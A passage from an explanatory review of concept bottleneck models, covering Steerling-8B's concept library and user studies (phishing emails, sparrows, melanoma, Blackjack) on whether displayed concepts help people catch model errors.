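| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the other six models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is about 11 per cent below them. After instruction training, it is about 26 per cent below the five remaining models. All of these models are small and old by current standards. They also learned from different texts, so the gaps don't measure how much the concept module itself lowers performance.

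Madsen and colleagues compared models of the same design with and without the module. They conclude that it imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. They say that their experiments cover three orders of magnitude of computing power, but in this comparison the largest budget was only about 31 times the smallest for models with concepts, and about 17 times for models without them. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these budgets, and it has no counterpart without concepts.

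Even a small loss in performance would be weak evidence that the library is sufficient. The remainder passes on whatever the concepts miss, so a model with a poor library would probably lose little as well.

### What the library leaves out

Some of the missing information is easy to describe. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the unnamed features include one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages, and others for typing errors and broken characters. People can easily check for all of these. They mostly concern the form of words, which the tags on topic, purpose and tone were unlikely to capture. The company says it can find thousands of such features, so the library could grow considerably before people run out of features they can name.

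Predicting missing tokens is also an unusually demanding task for a concept set. Labels such as "European geography" and "neutral tone" may describe a passage well, but they don't determine whether the next word is "Paris" or "Vienna". A library that isn't sufficient for this task could still be sufficient for sorting news by topic, and perhaps for rating reviews.

The project shows that a company can build a list of this size, label a trillion tokens with it and train a usable language model on the result. It doesn't show whether the list would be enough for any particular task, but outsiders could investigate that. They can run the model, though they can't repeat its training because Guide Labs didn't release the training code. For a set of news items or reviews, they could record only the model's estimates of the named concepts, train a new second step on those estimates and compare it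 with one that uses the whole of h. Human labels for some of the same texts would then help to show whether the estimates had done well because of leakage.

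## Whether people decide better with the concepts

A concept set meant for human oversight should help people catch the model's errors, but a high completeness score doesn't guarantee that it will. A radiologist might ignore ten accurate findings and accept the model's wrong grade. She might also reject a wrong grade because one finding on an incomplete list is plainly false.

Few studies test this directly. The people who rated Atlas's names, for example, never used the concepts to decide anything.

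### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of support in two studies. In the first, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people have seen phishing emails, but they may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". In the second, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Few people can tell these sparrows apart, but most can see whether a bird has a striped chest.

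Each model used six concepts, three for each answer. For emails, the signs of fraud were a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. The signs of a legitimate email were an update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply.

One group had no help, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the six concepts. The fourth could also switch each concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their own answers were right. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80 per cent.

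| Support | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 70% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the two columns to their left and could be off by about five points.

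In the email study, all three supported groups did better than the unaided group but didn't differ clearly from one another. In the sparrow study, only the two groups that saw concepts did clearly better than the unaided group, and they weren't clearly ahead of the group that saw only the answer. In both studies, people who saw concepts scored only two or three points more than they would have by always following the model.

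### When the model was wrong

Concepts did help people resist the email model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55 per cent of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, about as often as the unaided group on the same emails. The answer alone seems to have misled people, and the concepts offset this. The result is fragile, though, because each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong, and the group with editable concepts didn't show a clear gain.

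This pattern did not appear in the sparrow study. When the model was wrong, all three supported groups seem to have done worse than the unaided group, and the group with fixed concepts did worst. None of these differences is statistically clear. The unaided group's figure may also be too high, because Bogani and colleagues excluded many of its members for failing attention checks, and those who remained were probably unusually attentive. But the concepts helped mainly by leading people to accept correct answers more often.

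Whether this amounts to better decisions depends on how often the model is wrong. The email model classified 92.3 per cent of its test emails correctly, not 80 per cent. The published figures imply that when the model was right, people who saw its concepts were right about 87 per cent of the time. If they kept that rate, and were still right 68 per cent of the time when the model was wrong, they would score about 85 per cent with the model at its normal accuracy (0.923 × 87 + 0.077 × 68), which is lower than the model's own score. This is only a rough estimate, because people might defer more to a more accurate model and the study deliberately included difficult emails.

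### Which concepts people changed

People who could edit the concept values changed wrong values more often than right ones. In the email study, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong values and 9 per cent of the right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 per cent and 5 per cent. They still left most of the wrong values unchanged, whereas the simulated expert in the robot experiment reviewed every concept put forward for correction.

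On the sparrow task, people were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 per cent of the time when they changed none. On the email task, changing concepts made no clear difference (82 and 83 per cent). Bogani and colleagues think this is partly because the email concepts were vague. When two of them labelled the study's items separately, they agreed on 90 per cent of the sparrow concepts and 74 per cent of the email concepts.

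Their supplementary results suggest another reason. When they gave the email model's second step the dataset's own concept labels, it was right about 93 per cent of the time, hardly more than with the detectors' estimates. For the sparrow model, the same change raised accuracy from 81.4 to 100 per cent. Correct concept values could therefore fix the sparrow model's mistakes but few of the email model's, however carefully people edited them. (CUB's species-wide labels make the 100 per cent easier to reach than it sounds.)

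About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding these people raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86 per cent, which is clearly better than with the answer alone. On the photographs that the model got wrong, the group's accuracy rises from 60 to 65 per cent.

People who choose to click on concepts may be more careful, so this comparison can't show that clicking helped. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant in the email study didn't bring a comparable improvement. But the odds of a right answer still rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the unaided group for emails, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows. A difference in motivation could therefore still explain much of the improvement.

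### Three conditions for a benefit

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when users find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and interact with the model. These conditions are plausible, since someone who feels sure has little reason to consult the concepts, and nobody can correct a concept they can't recognise.

However, the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts, so either difference could explain the better result. A hard task with vague concepts would help distinguish the two explanations. Melanoma is an obvious candidate because experts agree so little on the warning signs in the seven-point checklist. Testing the third condition would require randomly assigning some people to review the concepts before they answer.

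### How many concepts a person can check

Six concepts fit easily on a screen, but the standard bird list has 112. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people cope with longer lists. Its 125 participants, recruited online, saw photographs that a neural network had sorted into types of scene, such as bedrooms.

Some participants received 8 concepts, and others received 16 or 32. For each photograph, they marked every concept as present or absent, and the interface used their marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. They then guessed which scene the network had chosen. Another group received ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

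| What people received | Present concepts they recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the highest-scoring scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept values gave the network's choice, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have reached 100 per cent. The shortfall of more than 35 points comes from people misjudging the concepts. People also spent less time on each concept when there were 32, about 1.4 seconds compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight.

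When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 per cent of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, although the interface showed how much less accurate the shorter explanations were. Only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. That limit is based more on people's preferences and the range tested than on a sharp drop in performance. Participants' recognition of concepts fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and nobody was asked to mark 64 concepts.

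A low limit on the number of concepts conflicts with sufficiency, because developers often make a list more complete by making it longer. They can keep a long list and show only the concepts that matter for each case. But even with Steerling-8B's limit of 32 named concepts per token, a 100-token passage could involve 3,200 concept values. A shortened display can also hide errors. If a model misses a bone spur and the screen lists only detected findings, the radiologist has no entry to correct.

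Checking concepts is also less useful if the model detects them less reliably than it predicts the label, because the user is then checking the less reliable part of the system. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple detectors on the features of a standard image network and found that concepts were often harder to detect than the labels they were meant to explain. For example, "bathroom" was easier to recognise than any of the five concepts that one method used to explain it, including "toilet" and "shower". Stronger detectors might narrow the gap.

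### Dermatologists with explanations in their own terms

Doctors might use the concepts better than online volunteers because they already know the vocabulary. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that looks for signs such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs, then lists the signs and marks where it found them.

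In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy averaged 66.2 per cent without help, 72.3 per cent with the system's diagnosis and 73.2 per cent when they also saw the explanation. The diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. With the explanations, 52 clinicians were more accurate and 34 were less accurate.

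A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 per cent when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half a lesion per doctor.

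The newer system showed only the sign it detected with the highest confidence, while the older one listed every sign it detected. Showing a single sign may have made the explanation easier to use, which would fit the results on long lists. But the newer system was also more accurate, and the dermatologists had fewer other questions to answer.

In both studies, the clinicians saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then with the explanation, so some of the improvement may come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but people can get better at a task without remembering individual cases. Giving half the doctors the explanations first would have addressed this.

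Neither study let doctors change the signs. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a concept model with 22 editable findings on 12 people with expertise in dermatology. Seven of them made 93 changes in total, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but not the diagnosis. Average accuracy was 78.6 per cent for those who made changes and 78.0 per cent for those who didn't, but a sample of 12 is too small to show whether making changes affected accuracy.

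### Confidence and trust

Explanations had a much clearer effect on the clinicians' attitudes than on their accuracy. In the 2024 melanoma study, adding explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent, but their accuracy barely changed. Measuring only attitudes would therefore have made the explanations look successful.

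More trust is useful if people trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. With explanations, the clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis slightly more often overall (79.5 per cent compared with 77.1). When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent, though that increase could be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues also showed the system's certainty with the explanations, but average trust was almost the same for certain and uncertain diagnoses (6.95 and 6.96).

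People who share a vocabulary can also give different reasons for their decisions. The signs that two clinicians chose for the same lesion overlapped by only 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical selections. The overlap between a clinician and the system was similar, at 0.27. Clinicians trusted the system only slightly more when its signs matched their own (a correlation of 0.087).

Bogani and colleagues found no clear difference in overall trust between the supported groups. People who had edited concepts were less inclined than the answer-only group to say that the system could outperform a human novice. They had presumably noticed its mistakes, so their lower trust may have been justified. They were no less confident in their own answers, and in the sparrow study the whole group with editable concepts was more confident than the unaided group.

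Visible mistakes can also make people reject good advice. When the sparrow model's answer was right but some of its displayed concepts were wrong, people who saw fixed concepts tended to accept the answer less often, while people who could edit the concepts did not. The two patterns differed (p = 0.042), but neither was clear by itself.

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Their dermatologists agreed with its original diagnosis in 81.8 per cent of cases where they changed nothing and 65.6 per cent of cases where they changed a concept. The model correctly diagnosed 70 per cent of the study's images, so they suggest that making changes helped doctors trust it to the right degree. But doctors probably changed concepts in cases where they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same difference even if they learned nothing from making the changes.

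### Why useful concepts may still be insufficient or unused

These studies can show that particular people do better on a particular task when they see the concepts, but not that the concepts are sufficient. Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses from the emails in their study because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud and none of the six concepts covers it. Their list therefore omits something that matters in a real inbox, yet it still helped people resist the model's errors. With the addresses left in, people might have caught those errors without any concepts.

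People can also make mistakes when a concept set is sufficient. In a second study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts covered the player's total, whether an ace counted as 11 and the dealer's cards, the facts that a standard strategy guide uses to determine the best move. The better of two models recommended that move 98.9 per cent of the time. Players who saw only its recommendation chose the best move 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for players who also saw its concepts.

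A gain in human accuracy also can't show that the model uses the concepts as named. The system in the 2025 melanoma study has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so its diagnosis need not depend on the signs it displays. It could correctly report a grey pattern that had no influence on its diagnosis. Seeing the pattern would still help the dermatologist, but she would be wrong to take it as the system's reason.

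A control group could help separate these effects. Some participants would see the model's real concept values, while others would see values from a different case with the same predicted answer. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would have to come from something other than the accuracy of the concepts, such as the prompt to look more carefully. None of these studies included such a group. It would also help to show each person more than two of the model's wrong answers, since catching errors is the main reason to show the concepts.
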